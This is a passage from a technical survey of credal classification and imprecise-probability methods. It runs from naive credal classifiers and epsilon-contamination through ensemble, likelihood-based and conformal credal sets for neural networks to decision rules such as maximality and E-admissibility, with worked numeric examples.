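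To decide whether class c′ beats class c″, the method looks for the mix that is worst for c′. In that mix, no imaginary case of c′ has the feature values of the new case, and every imaginary case of c″ has all of them. Only the share t of imaginary cases that belong to c″ is then left to choose. Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, reduce the comparison to a search over this one number:

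$$\inf_{0<t<1}\left[\frac{n(c'')+st}{n(c')+s(1-t)}\right]^{k-1}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{n(a_j,c')}{n(a_j,c'')+st}$$

For each pair of classes c′ and c″, the classifier computes the smallest ratio of the probability of c′ to that of c″ over all priors in the set. If this ratio exceeds 1, c′ is more probable than c″ under every prior, so the classifier discards c″. After comparing all pairs, it returns the remaining classes.

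Suppose the training data are four spam emails and four legitimate ones. A new email contains a link and comes from an unknown sender. Two of the spam emails had links and two came from unknown senders, while only one legitimate email had a link and one came from an unknown sender. From these frequencies alone, naive Bayes makes spam four times as probable as not, which gives it a probability of 0.80. With two classes, a ratio r corresponds to a probability of r/(1 + r), so the worst and best ratios give the lower and upper probabilities of spam:

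| Training emails | s | Probability of spam | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.80 | spam |
| 8 | 1 | 0.56 to 0.88 | spam |
| 8 | 2 | 0.40 to 0.91 | spam or legitimate |
| 80, in the same proportions | 2 | 0.74 to 0.82 | spam |

The first row is ordinary naive Bayes, the limit of the credal classifier as s goes to 0. In the middle rows, the classifier gives an answer if the designer picks s = 1 but not if the designer picks s = 2, although both values lie in Walley's recommended range.

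Under this formula, the method can become too cautious. If c′ has never occurred with one of the new case's feature values, a count in the numerator is zero, which makes the whole ratio zero. Then c′ can't beat any other class, however strongly the remaining features favour it.

Irrelevant features also cause problems. Suppose each class has ten training cases, s = 1, and some feature value occurs in five cases of each class. The value favours neither class, but including the feature lowers the worst-case ratio by at least 8 per cent, because the imaginary cases can count against c′ on every feature at once. Thirty such features reduce the ratio to less than a tenth of its original value.

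Corani and Zaffalon tested the classifier with s = 1 on 18 public data sets. They deleted 5 per cent of the feature values at random, trained on half the cases and tested on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. The credal classifier returned a single class for 91 per cent of the test cases. Naive Bayes was right on 83 per cent of those cases, but on only 48 per cent of the cases where the credal classifier returned several. On the data sets with more than two classes, the credal classifier's indecisive answers contained 2.6 classes on average, out of an average of 8.8, and included the true class 84 per cent of the time. It was least decisive on a data set of glass samples, which had seven classes and only about a hundred training cases.

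Corani and Zaffalon's results suggest that a simpler test, distrusting any naive Bayes prediction with a probability near one half, would miss some of the doubtful cases. Where naive Bayes gave its prediction a probability above 90 per cent, the credal classifier was indecisive in 1.5 per cent of cases, and naive Bayes was right on only 54 per cent of these. Conversely, on a spam data set with 1,300 training emails, the credal classifier gave a single answer in about 40 per cent of the cases where naive Bayes gave its prediction a probability between 50 and 55 per cent. The two methods differ because the width of the interval varies from case to case. The probability for an email with unusual features is based on few training emails, even if that probability is high.

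Naive Bayes is an easy baseline to beat, though, because it treats correlated features as separate pieces of evidence, which can push its probabilities towards 0 or 1. A precise classifier with more accurate probabilities would leave less room for improvement. The credal version also makes the same independence assumption.

### Filling gaps in the worst way

Learners commonly ignore missing values. This is safe if the gaps occur at random, but not if, say, heavy drinkers tend to skip a question about alcohol. The data alone usually can't show whether the gaps are random. Corani and Zaffalon's second version of the naive credal classifier lets the user declare which features have random gaps, separately for the training data and for new cases. For the other features, it considers every way of filling the gaps.

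The worst case is still simple to find. To test whether c′ beats c″, the method assumes that every missing value among the training cases of c′ differs from the new case's value, and that every missing value among the cases of c″ matches it. If the new case is also missing a value, c′ has to beat c″ for every possible value.

This protection made the classifier much less decisive in the experiments. When it treated randomly deleted values as possibly deleted selectively, the share of cases with a single answer fell from 91 to 33 per cent. The indecisive answers contained 6.0 classes on average, and naive Bayes was right on 74 per cent of those cases. Corani and Zaffalon accept that the method was too cautious for these gaps, and they recommend declaring gaps random wherever the user has grounds to. They found the classifier especially indecisive on data sets with many features or many categories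 per feature, because both increase the number of ways to fill the gaps. On one data set with seven classes and 19 features, only 18 per cent of cases received a single answer under a heavier rate of selective deletion. Training on a selected subset of the features raised this to 49 per cent.

More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Suppose 10 per cent of people leave a yes-or-no question blank and 60 per cent of the others answer yes. The true share of yeses could then be anywhere from 54 to 64 per cent, whether the survey covers a thousand people or a million.

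### Sets of means

The naive credal classifier needs features with a limited number of values, so users have to divide measurements such as height or temperature into bins. In *Imprecise Gaussian Discriminant Classification*, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2019) built a credal classifier that uses measurements directly. It extends Gaussian discriminant analysis, a precise method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the cases of each class. The distribution's mean locates its centre, and its covariance describes its spread and shape. The precise method assigns a new case to the most probable class, given these distributions and how common each class is.

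In the imprecise version, a set of priors gives each class a box of possible means around its sample average. With one feature of known variance 1, the box extends c/n on either side of the average, where n is the number of cases in the class and c is a constant the designer chooses, much like s.

Suppose two equally common classes have sample averages of 0 and 4, and a new case has the value 2.2. The precise method picks the second class, because 2.2 is closer to 4. With c = 2 and four cases per class, the first mean lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the second between 3.5 and 4.5. The new case could be as close as 1.7 to the first mean and as far as 2.3 from the second, so the classifier returns both classes. With forty cases per class, the corresponding distances are 2.15 and 1.85, so the classifier returns only the second class.

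When there are many correlated features, it is computationally hard to find exactly which mean in the box fits the new case worst. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2020), in *Distributionally robust, cautious inferences in supervised classification using imprecise probabilities*, report results on nine data sets, using a score that gives 0.65 of a point for a pair of classes that includes the right one. The average score rose from 83.7 to 84.0 per cent when all classes shared one covariance, and from 80.3 to 85.3 per cent when each class had its own.

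The set covers only the means, while the covariances and class frequencies remain single estimates. On a dermatology data set, the precise classifier with a separate covariance for each class scored 82.5 per cent and its cautious version 84.1, but the precise classifier with one shared covariance scored 96.6. Uncertainty about the means was evidently not the main problem there, so a set of means could help only a little.

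### Widening a finished estimate

Epsilon-contamination, which comes from robust statistics, produces a credal set from any distribution p that a learner has already estimated. The designer picks a number ε between 0 and 1 and forms every mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,q$$

where q can be any distribution at all. The extreme members of the set put all of q on a single outcome. If p gives a label a probability of 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.64.

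Walley's interval has the same form. Dividing the real and imaginary cases into two terms gives

$$\frac{n+st}{N+s} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{n}{N} + \varepsilon\,t, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{s}{N+s}$$

The imprecise Dirichlet model therefore contaminates the observed frequency by an amount ε that shrinks as cases accumulate. With s = 2, ε is 0.29 after five cases and 0.004 after five hundred. If a designer sets ε to a fixed value instead, the interval is as wide after five hundred cases as after five.

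A constant ε makes sense as protection against a wrong model, because more data won't correct a mistaken assumption. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) motivates contamination by the finding that small changes to the assumed distribution can greatly alter a statistician's conclusions. A constant ε is a poor way to represent a shortage of data, but it is convenient because it doesn't require the original counts. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes contamination as a way to inject uncertainty into an existing probabilistic model.

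### Sets of weights

Mauá, Cozman and colleagues (2017), in *Credal Sum-Product Networks*, applied contamination to a larger model. A sum-product network computes probabilities through layers of nodes, some of which multiply their inputs while others take a weighted average. The credal version lets the weights of each average vary within a set.

In a small example from their work, the top node averages the values 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the probability of the event is 0.45. Contaminating every set of weights with ε = 0.1 changes the lower values to ranges of 0.54 to 0.64 and 0.09 to 0.19. For the smallest result, the top node also moves as much weight as it can to the third value:

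$$0.18 \times 0.54 + 0.45 \times 0.54 + 0.37 \times 0.09 \approx 0.37$$

The same calculation in the other direction gives about 0.52. The network's single probability of 0.45 favours the answer 0, but the interval includes 0.5. Such bounds are quick to compute even in large networks. Deciding whether one class beats another can be much harder. It stays tractable for a single class variable when no internal node feeds into more than one other node, which is the case in the networks that most learning algorithms produce.

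Mauá and colleagues also used ε to measure how fragile each prediction is. For each image of a handwritten digit, they found the largest ε that left the predicted digit unchanged. Its median was 0.036 for correct predictions and 0.003 for wrong ones. The gap between the two highest class probabilities was nearly the same for both groups, with medians of 0.091 and 0.088. The result is encouraging but rests on few errors, because the network was right on 99.3 per cent of test images and there were only 70 images of each digit to divide between training and testing.

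Replacing a constant ε with Walley's model at each node does not guarantee that the intervals shrink. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke tried both kinds of weights in their multi-label experiments, and the cautious network's error rate did not converge steadily to the precise network's with either kind as the training data grew. They attribute this to the way the networks are learned, because each new training set produces a network with a different structure, so a weight in one network has no counterpart in the next and cannot converge to a fixed value. They conclude that skeptical abstention responds properly to a lack of data only when the credal set shrinks to a single distribution as cases accumulate.

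## Building the set from neural networks

Credal methods for neural networks build a set around the predictions of a few trained networks, or of just one. A designer can't add imaginary cases to a table of counts, because a network's probabilities come from thousands to billions of weights instead. Nor can anyone compute the exact posterior over those weights for one prior, let alone for a whole set of priors.

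### Hull and box

The usual starting point is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Suppose three members look at a photo of an animal:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Member B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Member C | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Range | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.35 |

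One credal set is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the three members. Another is the box, which contains every distribution whose probabilities fall within the three ranges in the last row.

The box always contains the hull, because an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers it averages. But the box can also contain distributions that aren't averages of the members. For example, (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) is within all three ranges and gives the dog a higher probability than the cat, even though every member, and so every average of the members, favors the cat by at least 0.05. If every mistake has a loss of 1, a skeptical classifier that uses the hull answers "cat", while one that uses the box can't rule out "dog".

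Löhr and colleagues concede that boxes are larger than necessary, but use them because they simplify the computations. Two numbers per class define a box, and checking whether a distribution belongs to it only requires comparing numbers, whereas the same check for a hull requires solving an optimisation problem.

The credal wrapper (Kaizheng Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds a box from the predictions of an ordinary ensemble. Credal ensembling (Vu-Linh Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) drops a chosen share of the members, those whose predictions are furthest from a representative one such as the average, and takes the convex hull of the remaining predictions.

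Löhr and colleagues tested both on data that many people had labelled. In ChaosNLI, a hundred people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In CIFAR-10H, about fifty people sorted each of 10,000 small photos into one of ten classes. The researchers treated the share of people who chose each label as the true distribution and measured coverage, the percentage of cases in which the credal set contains that distribution.

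With twenty members, the credal wrapper covered 45 per cent of cases on both data sets. Its intervals averaged 0.39 in width on ChaosNLI and 0.04 on CIFAR-10. Credal ensembling with no members dropped had equally wide intervals but covered only 30 per cent of cases on ChaosNLI and none on CIFAR-10. The hull is much less likely to contain the target distribution when there are ten classes, because a single weighting of the members has to reproduce all ten probabilities.

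Some of the misses on ambiguous photos may also come from noise in the human labels. When fifty people split evenly between two labels, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.07, which is more than the average width of the wrapper's intervals on CIFAR-10. An interval that narrow can miss the observed share even when it contains the true one.

The members of an ordinary ensemble disagree because of randomness in training, such as their starting weights. They all minimise the same loss on the same data, so they tend to cluster around the best-fitting model. Close agreement among them shows that this training procedure rarely finds other predictions, but the data might still allow them.

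### Models that fit almost as well

Löhr and colleagues therefore define the set by how well a model fits the data. The likelihood of a model h is the probability it gives to all the training labels together, L(h) = ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h). Its relative likelihood compares this with the best model's likelihood, and a model counts as plausible if the ratio reaches a threshold α:

$$\gamma(h) = \frac{L(h)}{\max_{h'} L(h')} \ \ge\ \alpha$$

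Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, so that the best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6. The relative likelihood of a fair coin is

$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{0.6^{6} \times 0.4^{4}} \approx 0.82$$

With α = 0.9 the plausible probabilities run from 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes a fair coin. With α = 0.8 they run from 0.49 to 0.70, which includes it. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, α = 0.8 gives a much narrower range, from 0.59 to 0.61.

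This definition doesn't require a prior, and it avoids belief inertia by dropping every model that fits much worse than the best one. The designer still has to choose α, which is not a confidence level. For a single unknown probability and plenty of data, a 95 per cent confidence interval corresponds to an α of about 0.15, and an α of 0.8 corresponds to only about 50 per cent confidence.

Nobody can list all the networks that pass the threshold, so the method trains a sample of them. It first trains a reference network in the standard way and treats it as the best model. It then trains the others, stopping each at a different level of relative likelihood. The levels are evenly spaced, starting at α. With five networks, including the reference, and α = 0.2, for example, the levels are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

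Stopping training early doesn't guarantee that the members will differ, because networks usually start with nearly uniform probabilities and then learn similar things. The method therefore assigns classes to members in turn and sets the bias term for each member's class to 100 in the last layer, so that the member starts out certain of that class. Before training, the credal set contains every possible distribution, and it shrinks as the members learn.

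These are the results with twenty members, next to those of the two methods that use ordinary ensembles:

| Method | ChaosNLI coverage | ChaosNLI average width | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 85% | 0.69 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.6 | 56% | 0.51 | 63% | 0.14 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 41% | 0.37 | 58% | 0.11 |
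| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 25% | 0.24 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Credal wrapper | 45% | 0.39 | 45% | 0.04 |
| Credal ensembling, all members | 30% | 0.39 | 0% | 0.04 |

Lowering α raises coverage but widens the intervals. The highest coverage on ChaosNLI, 85 per cent, comes with intervals so wide that they rule out very little. The credal wrapper achieves roughly the same balance there as relative likelihood with an α between 0.6 and 0.8. The main advantage of relative likelihood is that the designer can choose the balance and can reach levels of coverage that ordinary ensembles don't.

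The best α for coverage was the worst for detecting unfamiliar images. Löhr and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 photos with pictures of house numbers, which were not in the networks' training data, and computed an uncertainty score from each credal set. With α = 1, a random house number had a higher score than a random CIFAR-10 photo about 95 per cent of the time. With α = 0.2, the figure was 58 per cent, not much better than chance, because the sets were wide for CIFAR-10 photos too. With the credal wrapper, it was 96 per cent.

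In principle, the disagreement in such a set measures how far predictions can move before the fit becomes too poor. The experiments, though, seem to use a looser standard than the formula. With α = 0.2, the member that stopped at the threshold classified only 49 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photos correctly, while the reference network got 94 per cent right. Over 50,000 training photos, a likelihood one fifth of the best amounts to a difference of about 0.00003 in the average log-likelihood per photo, which is too small to explain the gap. The threshold appears to apply to the average fit per photo. If so, more data need not narrow the set the way it narrows the coin's interval, and α acts more like the constant ε of a contaminated estimate.

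### Perturbing one trained network

Training twenty networks is impractical when even one takes a lot of compute to train, or when only the network's developer has the training data. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) also uses a likelihood threshold but needs only one trained network.

A classification network first gives each class a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Decalibration adds a constant t to the score of one class, using the same constant for every case. If the network originally gave that class a probability of p, the new probability is

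$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{t}}{1 - p + p\,e^{t}}$$

The method adds a constant t to the network's score for "cat". Raising the score improves the fit on photos of cats and worsens it on all the others. The method finds the largest and smallest t that keep the relative likelihood at or above α, and these give the upper and lower probability of "cat" for any new photo. Repeating the search for every class gives one interval per class, and together the intervals form a box. The method shifts one class at a time because the lower bounds become hard to compute when all the scores can move together.

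Suppose the constants for "cat" are −1 and 1. A photo with an original probability of 0.6 gets the interval from 0.36 to 0.80, and one with 0.95 gets 0.87 to 0.98.

In this formula, the interval depends only on p and the two constants, so a strange photo and a familiar one get the same credal set if the network gives them the same probabilities. The naive credal classifier's intervals, by contrast, widen for cases with unusual features. With two classes, a skeptical classifier with these constants abstains whenever p lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and a designer could apply the same rule directly to the precise network. Decalibration therefore measures how far the network's overall tendency to predict a class can shift before the fit suffers, but it can't detect that the training data are less informative about one case than another.

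The results for unfamiliar images are consistent with this limit. With α = 0.95, decalibration gave house numbers a higher uncertainty score than CIFAR-10 photos 89 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for a credal wrapper with ten members. With α = 0.4 the figure fell to 30 per cent, so the familiar photos usually scored higher. But in the coverage tests on CIFAR-10, decalibration outperformed the relative-likelihood ensemble at high coverage and roughly matched it at medium coverage.

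The single network took 36 minutes to train. Ten members took 3.5 hours with relative likelihood, 5.9 hours as an ordinary ensemble and 8.3 hours with a Bayesian method. Prediction took 1.5 seconds with the single network and 11 to 13 seconds with ten members. The single network was therefore 6 to 14 times faster to train and about 8 times faster at prediction, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" Hofman and colleagues describe. The time saved is much greater for someone who already has a trained network, because decalibration requires no further training.

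This makes credal prediction possible for large pretrained models. Hofman and colleagues applied decalibration to TabPFN, which makes predictions for tabular data from examples in its input, and to CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP-2, which match images with text. They also tried BiomedCLIP, a medical model of the same kind. CLIP's original training data weren't available, so they measured the model's likelihood on the CIFAR-10 training photos. The method therefore doesn't need the original data, but it needs some labelled examples of the new task.

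Relying on the network's own confidence can be dangerous. In one medical image, BiomedCLIP misclassified a melanoma with high confidence, and its credal set was correspondingly narrow. CLIP, which is less accurate on skin images overall, classified the melanoma correctly and had a wider set.

### A guarantee from annotators

None of these methods guarantees how often the true distribution will fall inside the set. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) obtains such a guarantee from data in which many people labelled each case. It adapts conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to decide how wide its future predictions should be.

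Suppose the method sets aside 500 labelled cases for calibration. For each one, it measures the distance between the network's predicted distribution and the distribution of the annotators' labels. To cover 80 per cent of new cases, it picks the 401st smallest distance. The credal set for a new case then contains every distribution within that distance of the network's prediction.

For example, the distance might be half the sum of the absolute differences between class probabilities, and the 401st smallest value might be 0.25. If the network predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the set contains (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is 0.2 away, but not (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which is 0.3 away.

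The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's distance is then equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks, so it is among the smallest 401 at least 80 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds however bad the network is, though a bad network produces large sets. It applies to average coverage over all cases, so coverage can be far below 80 per cent for some kinds of case if it is higher for others.

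The set is larger if the network has matched annotators poorly in the past. In the simplest version, the same distance determines the set's size for every new case, whether easy or hard. A more adaptive version trains the network to predict a distribution over distributions, which lets the set's size vary from case to case.

On ChaosNLI, average coverage over ten random data splits met or exceeded the targets of 80, 90 and 95 per cent. With a target of 80 per cent, the simple sets for three example sentence pairs contained 24, 33 and 31 per cent of all possible distributions, while the adaptive sets contained 6, 47 and 8 per cent.

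The method needs labels from many annotators for every calibration case, which few data sets have, but single labels are enough to train the network. For CIFAR-10H, Javanmardi and colleagues took a network trained this way and used the annotators' label distributions only for calibration and testing.

Even fifty or a hundred annotators give only an estimate of the true distribution, and the guarantee applies only to that estimate. Javanmardi and colleagues prove a version for the true distribution, which requires the user to know an ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the noise in the estimate changes a case's distance by less than ε. The method then enlarges the allowed distance by ε and calibrates with a smaller error rate. For example, it calibrates at 5.3 per cent to keep a 10 per cent error rate when δ is 5 per cent. How to choose ε and δ in practice is still largely an open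 question.

In simulations with a known true distribution, coverage held in almost every setting, even when each case had only one label, but the sets could be large. For one example with three classes and a 95 per cent target, the simple set based on one label per case contained every possible distribution. With a hundred labels per case, it contained 6 per cent of them.

### Learning from credal labels

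Training itself can also use annotators' disagreement. In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) train a network on labels that are themselves credal sets. Suppose 30 of 50 people say a photo shows a cat, 15 say a dog and 5 say a fox. The credal label requires only that "cat" have a probability of at least 0.6. The other 0.4 may go to any class, including "cat". This is epsilon-contamination again, with an ε that depends on how much the annotators disagree.

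The network has two outputs that share most of their weights. The pessimistic output learns from the least favourable distribution in each credal label, which puts the free 0.4 on the class to which this output gives the lowest probability. The optimistic output learns from the most favourable distribution, which puts the 0.4 on the class to which it gives the highest probability. If both outputs currently predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the pessimistic target is (0.6, 0, 0.4) and the optimistic target is (1, 0, 0). The predicted credal set contains the two outputs and all their weighted averages, and the distance between the outputs is the uncertainty score. To give a single answer, the classifier uses their midpoint.

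This distance comes from disagreement among annotators, not from a shortage of evidence. Three annotators who all say "cat" produce a label with no uncertainty, just as fifty would. If thirty out of fifty say "cat", the label gives that class a probability range from 0.6 to 1, whereas Walley's model with s = 2 would give 0.58 to 0.62. Much of the label's uncertainty may therefore be aleatoric, since people would keep disagreeing about an ambiguous photo even if more of them labeled it.

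Wang and Chau trained the classifier on CIFAR-10H and tested it on 10,000 other photos. It was right on 87.0 per cent of them, the same as an ordinary ensemble of five networks. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the ensemble. They also had each method reject its most uncertain predictions first, and averaged its accuracy on the remaining predictions over all rejection rates. The new classifier averaged 97.1 per cent and the ensemble 96.9. Decalibration had the lowest average of the seven methods, 94.9 per cent, which is consistent with the limits of an uncertainty score based only on one network's probabilities.

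The advantage was larger when another network supplied the labels. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with a hundred classes, the new classifier was right on 77.2 per cent of photos and the ensemble on 72.7 per cent. But Wang and Chau had flattened the other network's probabilities here. The ensemble was trained to match the flattened values, while the optimistic output could move probability back to the leading class, which may explain part of the gap. When they instead started from ordinary labels and spread 5 per cent of the probability over the other classes, the ensemble was slightly more accurate, at 80.3 per cent against 79.3.

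Their theoretical guarantee covers only the midpoint. If every credal label contains the true distribution, the midpoint's expected loss is close to the best the network could achieve, plus a penalty that grows with the labels' width. The theorem doesn't cover how often the predicted credal set contains the true distribution, and labels built from a finite number of annotators may not satisfy its assumption.

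A model can also estimate disagreement among its own predictions separately from disagreement among annotators. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) attaches five small prediction heads to a language model. The heads predict attributes of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and their lowest and highest probabilities form an interval. A separate output learns to predict how much annotators disagree about each attribute.

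With a small language model on restaurant reviews, disagreement between the heads correlated at 0.25 with the classifier's errors, and the separate output correlated at 0.74 with the share of annotators who marked an attribute as unknown. On a data set about emotions, the two correlations were only 0.09 and 0.18, too weak to help much in deciding which texts need more training data and which need a human reader.

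## Turning a set of distributions into a prediction

The distributions in a credal set can lead to different predictions, so a designer also needs a rule for turning the set into a prediction. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility may each return several predictions. Gamma-maximin and its optimistic counterpart, gamma-maximax, return only one unless there is a tie. No rule has become standard. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, list maximality, E-admissibility and gamma-maximin as possible ways to use a credal prediction.

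### Six bets on a coin

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, separates all five rules with a small example. Someone knows only that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, and has to take one of six bets:

| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
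| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Interval dominance discards a bet if its highest expected gain is below another bet's lowest. Bet 5 pays 2.35 for certain and bet 4's expected gain never exceeds 2.30, so the rule discards bet 4 and keeps the rest.

Maximality discards a bet if a single rival has a higher expected gain under every distribution in the set. This also removes bet 6, because bet 1 pays 0.10 less on heads but 0.30 more on tails, so it has the higher expected gain whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75. Interval dominance keeps bet 6 because it compares bet 6's highest expected gain with bet 1's lowest, and these occur under different distributions.

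E-admissibility keeps only the bets that are best under at least one distribution. Bet 2 is best when the probability of heads is below 0.4, bet 3 between 0.4 and 2/3, and bet 1 above 2/3. Bet 5 is never best, because bet 3 beats it above 0.35 and bet 2 beats it below 0.41. Maximality keeps bet 5 because neither of those bets beats it over the whole range.

Gamma-maximin picks the bet with the highest guaranteed expected gain, which is bet 5. Gamma-maximax picks the bet with the highest possible expected gain, which is bet 2.

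A classifier works with losses instead of gains. Write L_P(a) for the expected loss of answer a under distribution P. The rules are then:

| Rule | Returns answer a if | Bets returned |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | for every rival b, the smallest L_P(a) is no more than the largest L_P(b) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Maximality | for every rival b, some P has L_P(a) ≤ L_P(b) | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| E-admissibility | some P has L_P(a) ≤ L_P(b) for every rival b | 1, 2, 3 |
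| Gamma-maximin | no rival has a smaller largest expected loss | 5 |
| Gamma-maximax | no rival has a smaller smallest expected loss | 2 |

Maximality and E-admissibility both require an answer to do at least as well as each rival under some distribution in the set. Maximality allows that distribution to differ from rival to rival, while E-admissibility requires the same one for all of them.

### How the rules relate

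Troffaes proves that the returned sets always nest in the same way:

$$\Gamma\text{-maximax} \subseteq \text{E-admissibility} \subseteq \text{maximality} \subseteq \text{interval dominance}$$

$$\Gamma\text{-maximin} \subseteq \text{maximality}$$

The gamma-maximax answer is E-admissible because no rival has a smaller expected loss under the distribution where that answer's expected loss is smallest. An E-admissible answer is best under some distribution, so no rival can beat it under all of them, and it is therefore maximal. If interval dominance discards an answer, some rival's worst case is better than that answer's best case, so the rival beats it under every distribution and maximality discards it too. The gamma-maximin answer is also maximal, because a rival that beat it under every distribution would have a better worst case, and no rival does. But the gamma-maximin answer need not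 be E-admissible, as bet 5 shows.

With two classes and no loss for a correct answer, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all give the same result, but they can differ when there are three or more answers. In the earlier example of three networks and an animal photo, the probability ranges for "cat" and "dog" overlap. Under zero-one loss, interval dominance uses only these ranges, so it returns both animals even on the convex hull, where maximality returns "cat" alone. The naive credal classifier's pairwise test is maximality under zero-one loss.

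Troffaes sees it as an advantage of E-admissibility that no random mixture of options can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution. Bet 5 can be beaten this way, because a person who takes bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 expects to gain 2.40 whichever way the coin lands, more than the 2.35 from bet 5. If the person may choose at random, maximality drops bet 5 as well, and the two rules coincide. The argument is weaker where a random choice is unacceptable, as it may be for a diagnosis. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives each rule a set of axioms, or conditions on choices, that only that rule satisfies. A designer can therefore defend either rule by accepting its axioms.

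### Which rules are skeptical

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke call a rule skeptical if its answer always contains the optimal prediction, whichever distribution in the set is the true one. E-admissibility is skeptical by definition because it returns every prediction that is optimal under at least one distribution in the set. Maximality and interval dominance are also skeptical because they return everything that E-admissibility returns. Under all three rules, enlarging the credal set can add predictions but never removes any. If the set contains only one distribution, they return the prediction that is optimal under it.

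The two gamma rules have no such guarantee, and they give a single answer however large the set is. In the earlier example, where the probability of label 1 is between 0.2 and 0.7, the worst-case expected loss is 0.8 for answering 1 and 0.7 for answering 0, so gamma-maximin answers 0. It would also answer 0 if the probability were between 0.44 and 0.46. With two classes and equal losses, both gamma rules always agree with a precise classifier that uses the midpoint of the interval, so their pessimism or optimism doesn't change the prediction.

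Gamma-maximin can return several answers when their worst cases are equal, but the slightest improvement to one of them breaks the tie. Maximality may keep two answers even after a small improvement to either, because each is still better than the other under some distribution in the set.

### Four distributions over two labels

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke illustrate the skeptical rules with two labels and four estimated distributions:

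| Vector | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | **0.4** | **0.4** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | **0.4** | 0 to 0.4 |
| 11 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **0.5** | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

Under zero-one loss, the best prediction is the most probable vector, shown in bold for each distribution. E-admissibility therefore returns 00, 10 and 11. Maximality discards 01 only if some other vector is more probable than 01 under all four distributions. Vector 00 is not more probable than 01 under the fourth distribution, and neither 10 nor 11 is under the first. Maximality therefore keeps all four vectors.

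Interval dominance also keeps all four vectors, because every vector's upper probability is at least 0.2, the largest lower probability. Both gamma rules pick 11, which has the largest lower and upper probabilities.

The contrast between E-admissibility and maximality holds only if the set contains just these four distributions. A convex credal set also contains the equal mixture of the first and fourth, which gives every vector a probability of 0.25. Under that mixture 01 ties for best, so E-admissibility on the full convex set also keeps all four vectors. No other mixture makes 01 optimal. A small change to the first distribution restores the contrast. If it gave 00 a probability of 0.41 and 01 a probability of 0.29, no mixture would make 01 optimal, but no single alternative would be better than 01 under every distribution.

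The paper's formula for maximality also contains a misprint. It returns the predictions for which "there exists" a rival that beats them, when the condition should be "there does not exist". As printed, it would return nothing in this example. *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen, 2022) gives the correct definition.

### Regions with a guaranteed probability

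A list of predictions that could be optimal isn't necessarily a list that probably contains the truth. Anyone who wants the second kind of list can use an imprecise highest density region, which is the smallest set of answers R whose lower probability reaches a chosen level:

$$\underline{P}(R) \ge 1 - \gamma$$

Here γ is the error rate that the user accepts. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, give an example with five classes and γ = 0.1:

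| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second distribution | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Third distribution | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Classes 1 and 2 together have a probability of 0.95 under the first distribution but only 0.80 under the other two. Adding class 3 raises the totals to 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95, so the region consists of classes 1, 2 and 3.

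Under zero-one loss, all five decision rules return only class 1, because it is the most probable class under every distribution. That prediction could still be wrong half the time. The third distribution alone also needs three classes to reach 90 per cent, so a large region may reflect only aleatoric uncertainty. By contrast, if maximality returns several classes, the distributions disagree about the best answer, unless there are ties.

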